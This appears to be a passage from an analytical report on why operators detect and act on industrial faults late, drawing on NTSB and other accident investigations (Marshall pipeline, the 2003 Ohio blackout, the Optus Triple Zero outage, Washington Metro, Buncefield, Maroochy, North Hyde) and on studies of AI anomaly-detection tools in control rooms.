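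The NTSB's figures suggest that software helps with large leaks. Of 28 pipeline systems with leaks above 50,000 gallons, 16 had computer-based leak detection, which was the first to detect the leak on six of them. Outsiders were first to find two of the 16 leaks on lines with software and five of the 12 on lines without it. But with so few cases, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the software's favour about one time in 11. Companies that buy leak detection may also have better meters and better-trained staff.

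Leak detection software also needs someone to oversee it. Shaw and colleagues found that pipeline companies usually appoint a manager or engineer for leak detection but rarely give that person control of budgets or staffing. Responsibility may fall to the metering, instrumentation or IT department. Calibrating the flow meters takes the most work of any maintenance task, so an understaffed department might well put it off. A meter that has drifted will either cause false alarms or hide leaks.

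Shaw and colleagues focused on the information that reaches the control room and did not examine its procedures in detail. In a related objection, the pipeline industry's associations argued that the draft would have been more valuable with a summary of the common deficiencies in personnel, procedures and technology (API/AOPL, 2012). This is a fair criticism for anyone interested in response delay, because we can know that the public found a leak first without knowing what the operator was doing at the time.

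### What practitioners say about AI tools

Researchers have built many programs that look for abnormal behaviour in industrial plants, but few plants use them. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025), in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, asked 18 people who protect such plants why. The study focused mainly on attackers who manipulate the process, for instance in electricity distribution or water treatment, though an operator who sees a strange reading may not know whether an attacker or a worn pump caused it.

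The interviewees said that besides detecting problems, they coordinate the operators' response to alarms and analyse data to improve the rules that trigger alarms. They often struggled with what comes after detection, above all with diagnosis, and Fung and colleagues propose that developers build AI tools for these tasks. This makes sense. In our pump example, a better detector would flag the abnormal speed sooner, but the operator would still need just as long to work out which of several causes was responsible.

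Two of the barriers to adoption were limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. A company that has never stored pump speeds, for example, has no data from which a program could learn normal speeds. Fung and colleagues recommend pilot projects in which practitioners can try out a model. This seems better than a sales demonstration, but a short pilot will probably include few real faults, so practitioners may learn more about the program's false alarms than about the faults it misses.

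Eighteen interviews can uncover a problem but can't show how common it is. People who agree to an interview about AI may also be unusually interested in it or annoyed by it. Still, the interviewees' emphasis on diagnosis fits the pipeline accidents, in which operators lost much more time between the alarm and the shutdown than before the alarm.

*From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) reports on TAMIS, a program in use to monitor electricity production for anomalies. Before it was introduced, the main difficulty was the number of alarms. TAMIS ranks deviations and sends experts a daily report, which they said let them concentrate on the most critical deviations. They also valued its use of explicit data features that pointed to physical causes, because these helped them decide faster.

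The developers collected this feedback on their own program, and it consists of users' opinions, not measured delays. A daily report suits slow faults much better than fast ones. It could help operators find a worn pump weeks sooner, but a rupture that begins just after the report goes out would not appear until the next one, nearly 24 hours later.

Most of the program's false positives came from events unlike anything in its training data. The developers count these as errors because nothing had broken, but an overseer might still want to hear about some of them. If our pipeline begins to carry a lighter fuel, for example, an overseer could learn from a flag on the pump speed that the old baseline no longer applies, even though there is no fault.

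Power-grid companies are also considering AI for alarms. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, draws on a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries. The survey asked where they were using or considering machine learning, and what stood in the way. The CIGRE working group chose five applications for in-depth study, including an assistant for managing alarms and writing reports. It also warned that reducing human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how the AI's outputs affect the grid.

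Only 58 of the 109 participants were system operators, the companies that run grids. Companies already interested in AI were probably more likely to take part, so the survey may overstate how widely the industry uses it. The answers also date from late 2022 and early 2023, before most current proposals for language-model assistants in control rooms. They are a better guide to the obstacles companies expected than to how control-room operators now work with these tools.

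### Faults that nobody reported

These studies count only faults that somebody noticed. Counts of leaks come closest to being complete, because spilled fuel usually becomes visible eventually. A sensor that reads 3 bar low for a month, until a technician recalibrates it during routine maintenance, may never appear in an incident report or interview. Surveys therefore can't be used to measure the share of drift that operators detect, however many operators respond.

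Asking more operators wouldn't reveal faults that none of them recognised. PHMSA (2008), a guide to human factors in pipeline control rooms, drew on interviews, surveys and risk ratings from more than 200 operators and supervisors at companies that had agreed to participate. A group that large can describe the conditions that make their work harder, and may know of mistakes that never led to an accident.

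The plant's data historian is another source, since it may record operators' actions as well as the plant's behaviour. According to *Managing the unexpected* (2025), little research has explored using these data to predict errors or indicate safety. A researcher could start from the date a technician found a sensor out of calibration and work back through the log to find when its readings began to diverge from those of neighbouring sensors. The log might also show whether any operator opened the sensor's trend screen in the meantime, which would help distinguish a failure to look from a failure to act.

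## Accidents in which warnings were missing or explained away

Accident investigators also work backwards from a known fault. They can compare the logs with recorded telephone calls and interviews, and often time each step to the minute, which field studies can almost never do. Three accidents, on a pipeline, a power grid and a telephone network, show that hours can pass in a staffed control room after something has gone badly wrong.

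### Marshall, Michigan, 2010

The Enbridge rupture near Marshall was the largest spill in the federal leak data. The line carried crude oil from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario, and Enbridge ran it from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reconstructs the 17 hours after the rupture.

On Sunday 25 July an operator began a planned ten-hour shutdown at 5:55 p.m. The pipe burst at 5:58, as he was stopping the last pumps. Three alarms appeared almost together, and two of them cleared within five seconds and then came back. In the same few seconds he stopped the Marshall pumps, as planned, so a sudden fall in pressure there looked much like something he had caused.

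By 6:03 he also had a severe alarm from the leak-detection software, a level reserved for the largest leaks. He told his shift lead, who called the analyst responsible for the software. At 6:05 the analyst told the operator that the cause was column separation, a gap of vapour that forms in the oil where the pressure drops too low, usually on high ground. The software registers such a gap as missing oil.

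The alarm then cleared, as leak alarms on this system always did when the flow stopped, whatever had caused them. Two operators told investigators that they stopped worrying about the low pressure once the alarm cleared, although the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero for the whole shutdown.

| Time | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58–6:05 p.m. | 7 min | Alarms arrive and the analyst explains them |
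| 6:05 p.m.–4:04 a.m. | 9 h 59 min | The line is shut down, and a new shift takes over |
| 4:04–5:03 a.m. | 59 min | First restart |
| 5:03–7:20 a.m. | 2 h 17 min | Staff discuss the missing oil and decide to try again |
| 7:20–7:52 a.m. | 32 min | Second restart |
| 7:52–11:17 a.m. | 3 h 25 min | Another shift takes over, and a manager declines to send anyone to look |
| 11:17–11:18 a.m. | 1 min | An outsider telephones, and staff close the valves |

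The shift handover at about 8 p.m. was verbal, and Enbridge required no written record. The incoming operator heard about the planned restart but not about the alarms. One of the incoming shift leads said nobody had told him about the leak alarm, the shutdown or the restart. The new shift therefore had no particular reason to question a pressure of zero on a line that was supposed to be idle.

When the operator restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., the severe leak alarm returned within eight minutes. A second analyst also blamed column separation. Company rules required the operator to shut down if he could not resolve a column separation within ten minutes, but a shift lead and the analyst told him to keep pumping. The other shift lead turned to a draft procedure, which started the ten minutes only after the estimated time needed to refill the pipe. He estimated that refilling would take about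 20 minutes, assuming that the missing oil had drained to lower ground and into the terminals rather than leaked.

During the restart, the operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." At about 5:00 he reported that he was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour. Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the start, equal to 11 minutes of pumping at that rate. Under another company procedure, staff were to treat a volume difference above 10 percent as a confirmed leak. The shift lead had him stop the line, but treated the shutdown as the end of a failed attempt to close the gap, not as a response to a leak.

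At 6:35 a shift lead and the analyst discussed the problem by telephone with the supervisor on call. The supervisor thought they could either call it a leak or call it column separation and try again. The analyst said the alarm was false because the software was unreliable during column separation, and the supervisor told them to try again. The terminal operator in Sarnia later said he had raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst, who dismissed it. The second restart also failed to build pressure. Before his shift ended, the pipeline operator told the terminal operator that it looked like a leak and added, "Something about this feels wrong."

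The next operator saw the drop in pressure at Marshall in the previous day's trend and told his shift lead at once. At 10:16 the other shift lead asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk along the line. The manager wasn't convinced, saying "We haven't had any phone calls," and agreed to a third restart. An hour later a gas-company worker called to say oil was running into a creek.

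People had been calling 911 since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters searched with a gas detector that probably wouldn't have registered the oil unless they were very close to it. Seven more calls came in over the next 14 hours. Dispatchers told callers that the fire department had already investigated, and they never contacted Enbridge.

If we count the severe leak alarm as the first flag, the detection delay was at most five minutes and the response delay was 17 hours and 15 minutes. The NTSB describes the release as undetected for over 17 hours because it dates detection to when the control room accepted that there was a leak, which makes the response delay one minute. As at Winchester, faster leak-detection software could have saved only a few minutes.

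The two restarts accounted for most of the oil released, although the ten hours of shutdown made up most of the delay. According to the NTSB, the restarts pumped in 683,436 gallons, or 81 percent of the total, in about an hour and a half. At that average rate, stopping after ten minutes and not trying again would have limited the pumping to roughly 75,000 gallons.

### An explanation that fitted every alarm

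The analysts' explanation, column separation, was a familiar one. In 2010, staff called on an analyst about leak alarms 1.6 to 4.2 times per 12-hour shift, and one analyst estimated that three in five of those calls were due to column separation. That implies roughly 700 to 1,800 cases a year across Enbridge's pipelines. Few of the operators or shift leads involved had ever experienced a rupture.

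Enbridge had recorded only three such alarms on this line in the previous year and none before that, and none of the three pointed to the Marshall area. The land there is also fairly flat, with a rise of 100 feet some 13 miles downstream. An analyst thinking about leak alarms in general would expect column separation, but one who looked up this line would at least be surprised to find it near Marshall.

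The alarm itself could not settle the matter, because a rupture also leaves a void in the pipe, and the software displays that void as column separation. The staff therefore used a sign that both conditions produce to dismiss one of them. We can see what would have helped by writing the problem as odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the pipe has burst ÷ chance of it if there is only a vapour gap)

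Suppose, using invented figures, that column separation is 500 times as common as a rupture. If a leak alarm is equally likely in both cases, the odds against a rupture stay at 500 to 1 however many alarms arrive. Now suppose that, after enough pumping to fill the pipe, pressure is still near zero in nearly every rupture but in only one column separation in 50. The odds fall to about 10 to 1. If flat ground is also a tenth as common among column separations as among ruptures, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds fall to about even, and nobody should restart a pipeline at even odds of a rupture. Information about both the pressure and the terrain was available in the control room before the second restart, and none of it came from the software that the analyst distrusted.

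The second analyst had a real reason to distrust the software. During the first restart he realised that it had not been set up for some closed valves at another station, Niles, which may have produced extra signs of column separation. He corrected the settings at about the time the operator stopped the line. The severe alarms came back on the second restart, when the incorrect settings could no longer explain them.

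Nobody was responsible for ruling out a leak first. Control room staff expected the analyst to pronounce each alarm "valid" or "false". Under the analysts' flowchart, which used neither word, they were to report that the software was unreliable and leave the decision to restart to the operator. After the accident, the second analyst said that examining the pressures for a leak was the operator's job. The operator and the supervisor had both relied on the analyst. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's leader, although nobody had given him that role.

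Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when its staff took a rupture at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, for column separation and instrument error, and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. The company responded with the ten-minute rule, which addressed the right danger but still left staff to decide when an exception was safe. By 2010 they were used to exceeding the limit, since pumping a little longer often did close a vapour gap. Each time that worked, the rule must have seemed less necessary, yet managers still counted on it to keep any spill small.

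### Ohio, 2003: an alarm system that stopped without warning

At Marshall the alarms worked but people explained them away, whereas in an Ohio power company's control room the alarm processor failed. This program turns incoming measurements into the alarms operators see and hear. It stopped working at 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003 with no sign that it had failed, and the operators took about an hour and a half to suspect it. High-voltage lines were failing in the meantime, but the grid looked quiet to anyone who relied on alarms. Soon after 4 p.m. the failures spread into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

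Most of the time lost in this accident was detection delay, because there was no warning to misread. The operators also had to find two faults, one in the grid and one in the program that should have alerted them to grid problems. The program fault hid the grid fault, and by the time the operators suspected the program, they had less than half an hour left.

Removing nuisance alarms is worthwhile, but it also makes a dead alarm system harder to notice, because operators are used to longer silences. If alarms arrive at random, the chance of hearing none for a period t is e^(−t/g), where g is the average gap between alarms. A silence four times as long as the average gap therefore has a chance of just under 2 percent. In a control room that normally gets an alarm every five minutes, that means 20 quiet minutes should prompt a check. At the pipeline company that cut its leak alarms after Gramercy,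 which gets one every 24 minutes, the equivalent silence is 96 minutes. Real alarms come in bursts, which makes long silences more common than the formula predicts, so operators should wait longer than these figures before becoming suspicious.

A machine can do this check much faster. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, considered the August 2003 blackout report, among other documents, when it drew up a standard on real-time monitoring, according to its filing proposing the standard. The standard, *TOP-010-1(i)*, requires the companies that operate transmission lines and those that balance supply with demand to have an alarm process monitor, which notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. The requirement also follows a recommendation from a NERC task force on real-time tools, according to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)*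 (2020), which gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples of such monitors.

A heartbeat monitor checks for a signal that is due at regular intervals, so a missing signal is informative. Suppose the alarm processor sends one every ten seconds and the monitor alerts the operator after three are missing. The detection delay is then about 30 seconds, whether the grid is busy or quiet.

The protection depends on how engineers build it. NERC allows the monitor to be part of the monitoring system or separate from it, and a monitor on the same server could fail along with the program it checks. A program may also keep sending its heartbeat after it has stopped handling alarms properly. Engineers could guard against that by periodically sending an artificial alarm through the whole chain and checking that it reaches the screen. NERC says proof of compliance can include operator logs, computer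 printouts or system specifications. A test log is better evidence than a specification because it shows that the monitor actually alerted the operators.

### Australia, 2025: emergency calls that did not connect

Optus is Australia's second-largest telecommunications company. On 18 September 2025 its contractor Nokia was upgrading a firewall, a device that controls traffic through the network. The work began at around 12:30 a.m., according to a situation report from Australia's Department of Infrastructure. An engineer isolated the firewall without first diverting the traffic that used it. Ordinary calls took another route, but calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, did not. Over almost 14 hours, about three quarters of the roughly 600 emergency calls from the affected parts of the network failed. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports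 that two deaths are linked to the outage, down from an initial four.

The Optus board commissioned an independent review, led by Kerry Schott. It found that Optus and Nokia took about 13 hours to learn of the problem, as reported by Newell, in *Optus triple-0 failure*. But there were earlier warnings. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a critical reading of the review on a blog about system failures, lists the ones that people or monitoring missed:

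- An alert reached Nokia during the upgrade, and its engineers took it for a false alarm caused by the work.
- An alert also reached Optus, whose engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the upgrade explained it. Neither company investigated further.
- The engineers who checked the network after the upgrade did not notice that more calls were failing.
- Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which could not reveal a failure in one region.

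Telstra, a rival that answers all Triple Zero calls under a government contract, also failed to see the outage in national figures. It told a parliamentary inquiry that its systems had shown nothing unusual. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra answers an average of 32,000 emergency calls a day, which works out to about 18,700 in 14 hours. The missing Optus calls came to about 2 or 3 percent of that, which Telstra said was within normal variation. Telstra also looked for phones that had switched to another company's network to get through, but there were 66 over the whole period, too few to stand out.

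A monitor for the affected region could have detected the failure very quickly. About 600 calls in 14 hours is 43 an hour. Suppose 2 percent of emergency calls normally fail, independently of one another, and the monitor raises an alarm after three failures in a row. It would give a false alarm about once every four months. With three quarters of calls failing, it would raise the alarm after between five and six calls on average, or about eight minutes. At night, with perhaps a quarter as many calls, it would take half an hour. The 2 percent is an assumption, but even a much less sensitive rule would have saved most of the 13 hours.

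Callers also gave warning, because some who could not reach Triple Zero rang Optus. Call-centre staff first checked that they were not in immediate danger. According to the review, as quoted by Newell, the staff then looked for a fault in the caller's device or the nearby network. Nobody had told them of an outage, so they treated each report as a technical problem and did not pass it on. This was a sensible way to handle one faulty phone, but it meant that nobody would notice a network fault from several similar complaints in one morning unless someone compared them.

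Optus had rolled back the change by about 2:20 p.m., when it sent Telstra two text messages a second apart. The first reported a problem with emergency calls in South Australia and Western Australia, and the second said that it was resolved and appeared to have affected only about ten calls. Optus learned of about 100 affected callers only after 8 p.m., and by midnight it knew of more than 600. The repair ended the outage, but checking on the people who had needed an ambulance required a list of them, which took about ten hours longer.

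The regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus Mobile to the Federal Court, alleging that on 1,005 occasions it breached its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls. The allegations concern the calls that failed, not how long Optus took to notice. The regulator had already imposed more than $12 million in penalties over emergency calls during an Optus outage in November 2023.

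### Who was supposed to prove the explanation wrong?

The three accidents divide their delays differently:

| Accident | Start to first flag | First flag to effective action |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall | At most 5 minutes | 17 h 15 min |
| Ohio, alarm processor | About an hour and a half | None before the blackout |
| Optus | Probably short, since alerts came during the upgrade | Most of the 14 hours |

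In all three accidents, people had a harmless explanation for what they saw. The explanation was a vapour gap at Marshall and the upgrade at Optus, while in Ohio the lack of alarms suggested a normal afternoon. These explanations persisted because new evidence tended to fit them. At Marshall, more pumping produced more leak alarms, which operators took as further signs of a vapour gap. An upgrade can set off harmless alerts, but it is also a likely time for somebody to break something, so an alert during one deserves more attention than usual.

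The missing step was a quick check by someone whose job was to disprove the harmless explanation. Suppose the previous fifteen firewall upgrades had all set off harmless alerts (the published accounts don't say whether they did). An engineer might then reasonably estimate about a 6 percent chance of a real fault at the next upgrade. If looking up the region's failed calls takes five minutes, the check is worthwhile when a real fault would do more harm than the loss of 5 / 0.06, or about 83 minutes, of the engineer's time. An emergency-call outage does far more harm than that. So not checking could have been a mistake even if the engineers were right to think that the alert was probably harmless.

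A company could check the pressure trend every time it suspects a vapour gap, which is how the operator on the last Marshall shift found the drop. Sending someone to inspect the pipeline costs more, and with several suspected gaps a day, a company couldn't do it every time. It could also name the person who must rule out a leak, and have someone else decide whether to grant extra time.

Authority was a problem in two of the cases. At Marshall, the people who decided to continue generally knew less about the state of the line than the operator who was pumping. The regional manager judged it from a telephone call, and the supervisor lacked the technical knowledge to question the analyst, according to the NTSB. The operator had the authority to stop the line at any time, but he had three and a half years' experience and assumed that his shift leads knew at least as much as he did. At Optus,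 callers' reports reached the call-centre staff, who could not repair the network, but not the engineers who could. The operators in Ohio, by contrast, needed a working display more than they needed permission.

Enbridge's Chicago manager also took the lack of outside calls as evidence against a rupture, reasoning that people would smell one and call the company. People did smell it, but they did not call Enbridge. A lack of calls is good evidence only if a call would probably have reached the person relying on it. The manager could have checked this by calling the fire department in Marshall.

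### Judging decisions after the outcome is known

Knowing how these accidents ended can make them seem more predictable than they were, an effect called hindsight bias. A report can strengthen this bias by leaving out what else the staff were dealing with. The Marshall operator was responsible for three other pipelines, and the eleven alarms that pointed to the rupture in the first five minutes came during a planned shutdown.

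The Schott review called it "astounding" that engineers could overlook alerts because of ongoing upgrade work. The blog Surfing Complexity objects that signals in real operations are often ambiguous, and that the review never examines why attributing the alerts to the upgrade made sense at the time. The review also blames a lack of disciplined adherence to procedure, although the engineer carried out the chosen procedure as written and three reviewers had approved it. In six earlier upgrades of this type, engineers had not isolated the equipment. This time the engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall as a precaution, which cut off the calls.

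The verdict on a setting can depend heavily on which failure a reviewer considers. Optus let emergency calls try to connect for only ten seconds, while other companies allowed between 150 and 600, and according to the blog this contributed to the outage. But Optus had cut the limit from 600 seconds to help a phone model that could not reconnect after a failed emergency call. A reviewer of that earlier problem might have praised the change.

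The criticism is convincing about the review's language and its lack of curiosity. But we can still judge fairly what people did, and one safeguard is to use only standards and evidence that existed beforehand. The Marshall case holds up well under that test. Enbridge had written its ten-minute rule 19 years earlier. The operator said on a recorded line that the pipeline might be leaking, before anyone knew that it was, and the terminal operator says he had doubts that morning. The case against the Optus engineers is weaker, because we don't know how many harmless alerts they normally saw during upgrades or what their screens showed.

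Even at Marshall, some of the findings should be read with caution. The NTSB describes a culture that accepted breaking the ten-minute rule, based partly on one operator's statement that staff had become accustomed to exceeding it. To judge how unusual the night was, we would want to know how often operators exceeded ten minutes and how often the column then closed as they expected.

### The catches that never become reports

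Investigations like the one at Marshall and the 13 in the NTSB's 2005 study rarely cover leaks that operators stopped promptly. If an operator sees the same alarms, checks the trend and finds that the cause was a vapour gap, there is nothing to report, so in the cases investigators see, the harmless explanation was almost always wrong.

If Enbridge staff attributed between 700 and 1,800 alarms a year to column separation, they were presumably right nearly every time, which matters for estimates of how well people perform.

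Looking only at accidents can also mislead us about causes. Thin handovers preceded the restarts at Marshall, but that doesn't show that thin handovers cause long delays. Suppose that 80 percent of all shifts have thin handovers, including 80 percent of those that catch a rupture promptly. We would then expect about 80 percent of disasters to involve a thin handover even if it made no difference. Finding the same weakness in three accidents doesn't solve this problem, particularly when we picked them because they illustrate it. To learn whether handovers matter, a researcher would need to compare the failures with ordinary shifts and with shifts that caught a rupture promptly.

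Companies already hold much of the data needed for such a comparison. A pipeline company could take every severe leak alarm from the past five years of its log and record the explanation staff accepted at the time, how long they took to confirm it, and what actually caused the alarm. Network operators could do the same for alerts during upgrades. Most entries would be routine, but they would show how often staff checked the explanations they had accepted.

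## Records that held the warning for months or years

Staff at Marshall had 17 hours to reconsider what they were seeing, but warning signs can sit in a company's records for far longer. A railway, a fuel depot, a sewage network and an electricity substation all had such signs weeks, months or years before anyone connected them or acted on them.

### Washington Metro, 2009: alarms that deleted themselves

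On 22 June 2009, a Metro train in Washington, D.C., ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train. An automatic system controlled the distance between trains, and the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how it failed to detect the stationary train.

Each section of the line has a transmitter that sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. A train's wheels divert the signal, and when the receiver loses it, the system treats the section as occupied. At Fort Totten, stray pulses from a transmitter's electronics passed through the equipment rack to the receiver's electronics and imitated the signal. The system therefore treated the section as empty while a train was standing in it, and commanded the train behind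 it to travel at 55 miles an hour.

Software in the control centre raised an alarm whenever a track section seemed wrongly occupied or wrongly vacant. It raised about 5,000 alarms a week of the first type and 3,000 of the second, or an average of one every 76 seconds. Around 100 of the railway's 3,000 sections caused most of them. Metro had classified these alarms as minor, so the software deleted any that staff did not acknowledge within 60 seconds. The NTSB concluded that the staff could not have been expected to know about the danger.

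The alarms disappeared from the screen, but the underlying data stayed in the archive. Entries about the section where the trains collided had built up in several places over 18 months.

| Date | What happened | Where the entry was |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 December 2007 | The section intermittently shows trains that aren't there | Control centre's data archive |
| 28 February 2008 | Staff open a work order for the false readings, and close it in September without noting what they did | Maintenance system |
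| 17 June 2009 | A crew reports false readings after replacing a part, and the maintenance desk opens a new work order | Maintenance system |
| 17 or 18 June 2009 | An inspection crew sees false readings too | Logbook in the equipment room |
| 17–22 June 2009 | The section fails to detect almost every real train | Control centre's data archive |

The fault became dangerous on 17 June, when the crew raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 percent to get the new part working. This made the stray pulses strong enough to hide real trains. Until then the section had shown trains that weren't there, which can delay traffic but doesn't cause collisions. It continued to show false trains after the change, so staff saw a familiar nuisance. The crew stayed to watch two trains pass and thought the system had detected both, but according to the archive, it had missed the first.

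The work order was one of only ten open repair orders on that line, so too many alarms can't explain why nobody followed it up. Managers reviewed a list of incident tickets, and this order never appeared there because it had no ticket attached. The inspection crew didn't know about it. In the five days before the crash, staff completed nine other repair orders and gave priority to faults that held up trains. Almost every train briefly lost its speed command in the section, but this often happened in heavy traffic, and drivers reported nothing.

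Metro also had a much older warning. In June 2005, two drivers near Rosslyn station each saw a train ahead, braked by hand, and stopped about 50 and 20 feet short of it. An engineer heard about this by chance while working on another fault. He and two colleagues checked the data and found that a section of track had failed to detect a train. They suspected a short circuit between two cables, couldn't confirm it, and replaced all the section's equipment. After the 2009 crash, the NTSB asked Metro to look further back in its data. The same section had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least October 1988, when the surviving data began. Metro had therefore stored evidence of the fault for more than 16 years before detecting it.

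In 2005, the engineers wrote a program to search the archive for trains that the system had stopped detecting. It flags a section that becomes vacant less than three seconds after the next one becomes occupied, because even a short train can't clear a section that fast. They also told technicians in a bulletin to test the middle of each section as well as the ends, since a faulty section could pass at the ends.

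Neither measure lasted. The engineers ran the program weekly for about a year, then handed it to the maintenance department and recommended a monthly check of three peak hours. Some managers later said their staff were running it monthly or even weekly, but a Metro superintendent could find no records of this. Investigators interviewed six technicians and supervisors, and none of them knew about the bulletin. The inspection crew that visited the section just before the crash tested only one end of it, which passed.

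A monthly check could easily have missed this fault even if staff had carried it out faithfully. The section failed to detect trains for only five days, so the check had about a one-in-six chance of falling in that period.

But another section of track, on the other side of Fort Totten station, had been failing to detect trains since December 2007. Technicians knew about it and replaced parts four times between January 2008 and April 2009. They tested and passed the section each time, but the archive shows that it kept missing trains. Running the program a week after each repair would probably have shown that the problem remained.

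### Buncefield, 2005: a gauge that kept sticking

Metro's archive was fairly complete, but hardly anyone looked at it. At the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, part of the history never reached a shared record.

On the night of 10 December 2005, the Buncefield depot was filling a tank with petrol. The tank had a gauge that showed staff the level and an independent switch meant to stop filling automatically if the level got too high (the official report, Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*). The gauge stuck and the switch didn't work, so the control room had no warning before the overflow, explosion and fire (Brazier 2011, *Buncefield*). Petrol kept flowing in for three hours after the gauge's reading stopped changing (Automation World's *UK Fire Probe Could Have Broad Impact*). Courts later convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines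 and costs (HSE's *Buncefield response*).

The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, according to a secondary account by BTW Media. That is about once every eight days. Supervisors sometimes restored the reading by "stowing" the gauge and sometimes called the maintenance contractor. They didn't consistently record the episodes in the defect system.

If four supervisors shared the shifts equally, each would have been on duty for only three or four of these 14 episodes in more than three months. The contractor would have known only about the ones that led to a call. To see all 14, someone would have had to combine the supervisors' memories with the defect system and the contractor's visit reports.

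Howard (2013) points out in *The Buncefield Incident* that the repairs also seemed to work, because the gauge was working when the engineer left. But it stuck again after each visit, and Howard found no sign that anyone had considered fitting a new gauge head.

When a fault returns soon after a repair, that is strong evidence that the repair failed. If a properly repaired gauge sticks once a year on average, the chance that it sticks within eight days is about 2 percent, so staff should have doubted the first repair as soon as the gauge stuck again. To do that, they had to treat the second fault as a result of the last repair. A technician who receives it as a new job will naturally free the gauge, check that it moves, and close the job.

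Operators could also have noticed the last episode on the night it happened. The level in a tank can't stay constant while petrol is flowing in, so a screen that showed the inflow beside the level would have revealed the stuck gauge long before the tank was full.

### Maroochy Shire, 2000: faults in a new system

In Maroochy Shire, Queensland, a person deliberately caused faults in the council's newly installed SCADA system for its sewage network between late January and 23 April 2000. The system lost contact with equipment and control of pumps, raised false alarms and failed to raise others, and the settings at pumping stations changed. CyOTE (2025), an American programme on the security of operational technology, dates the first faults to January and February, when they led the firm Hunter Watertech to investigate.

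Badly configured new equipment can cause all of these symptoms, so staff checked ordinary causes first. One person involved recalled in Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul* that they worked through all the small things that might explain the alarms, the pumps and the changing settings. Then, at around 11 one night, a systems engineer was changing the settings at some pumping stations and saw them change back at once. After about half an hour of this, the staff realised they had an intruder.

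Weeks of delay are easier to understand here than at Buncefield, because a new system has no baseline of normal operation. Staff also expect to find faults during installation and fix them one by one.

The fault count could still have helped. Suppose staff see 20 faults a week and fix five wiring and software defects that they think are responsible. If they still see 15 faults a week, those defects explained only about a quarter of the faults. Each ordinary cause they remove without much improvement makes the remaining ordinary causes less likely. Working through the ordinary causes was therefore useful, even though it took a long time.

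A test that distinguished between the explanations settled the matter. A wrong setting normally stays wrong until someone corrects it, and then stays correct; it doesn't change back within moments, night after night. If the system had logged every change of settings, a reviewer could have made a similar test much earlier by comparing the log with the list of jobs engineers had carried out and looking for changes that no job explained.

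It is hard to tell from the public record how reasonable the staff's first explanation was. Abrams and Weiss based *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* on court proceedings, a presentation by the water utility and other public documents. Prosecutors concentrate on the faults they can attribute to the defendant. We would want to know how many genuine installation faults the staff were dealing with in the same weeks.

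### North Hyde, 2025: one reading, nearly seven years

The last case concerns a transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity and, unlike an automated controller, makes no decisions. But engineers test its condition and store the results, so people can overlook a warning about it in much the same way.

Late on 20 March 2025, a transformer at the North Hyde substation in west London failed and caught fire. More than 71,000 customers lost power, and Heathrow Airport closed. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, identifies the most likely cause as moisture in a bushing, an insulated connection through which current enters the transformer. Because of the fire damage, the cause is unlikely to be established with more certainty.

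In July 2018, an oil sample from that bushing had shown moisture in the most serious category. Under the guidance of the owner, National Grid Electricity Transmission, such a reading indicated "an imminent fault" and meant the bushing should be replaced. The transformer was supposed to stay out of service until staff had done this or taken other precautions. Someone entered the reading in the company's online system, but nobody acted on it in the six years and eight months before the fire. On the night of the fire, the automatic protection disconnected the transformer in about 110 milliseconds.

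Here nobody needed to join up a series of small faults, because one entry was enough. The company lacked an effective check that a serious reading had led to a repair. NESO describes several later occasions on which someone might have noticed:

- In December 2020 the company issued a clearer procedure for oil sampling, but it didn't require staff to go back over old results.
- Staff planned basic maintenance for October 2021, October 2022 and September 2024. They postponed it for more urgent work, then because of a problem on a neighbouring transformer, and then because of a defect at another substation.
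- From December 2022 the company required surveys every three months to compensate for the overdue maintenance. The last, in December 2024, found nothing of concern. The next was due three days after the fire.

Each postponement had a reason, and a manager who saw only that a transformer's service was overdue and its surveys were clean had little cause for alarm. But the surveys measured heat and radio interference, so they couldn't detect moisture, though they might have detected damage it caused. NESO also notes that basic maintenance didn't include oil sampling, so doing the maintenance on time would have given staff a chance to find the problem but no guarantee.

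The company's condition score for the transformer was also reassuring, at 12.7 on a scale from 0 (new) to 100 (end of life). The score left out bushings because engineers can replace them. That makes sense for deciding when to buy a new transformer, but it would have misled anyone who used the score to judge the risk of failure.

The 2018 warning may have been weaker than it sounds. A fault described as imminent took nearly seven years to occur, if moisture was indeed the cause. To judge how well the reading predicted failure, we would need to know how many other bushings in the same category failed, and how soon. But this uncertainty doesn't excuse the inaction, because a second oil sample would have been a cheap way to reduce it. Ofgem, the energy regulator, opened an enforcement investigation into the company in July 2025 (Hull Daily Mail, 2025).

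### How often to read the log

Log review means checking stored records at set intervals for problems that nobody noticed at the time. NERC's security standard CIP-007 requires it for the computer systems that matter most to the North American grid. At least every 15 calendar days, companies must review a summary or sample of logged events, such as failed logins, to find undetected security incidents. A review like this might help find an intruder like the one at Maroochy, but it doesn't cover oil samples or sticking gauges.

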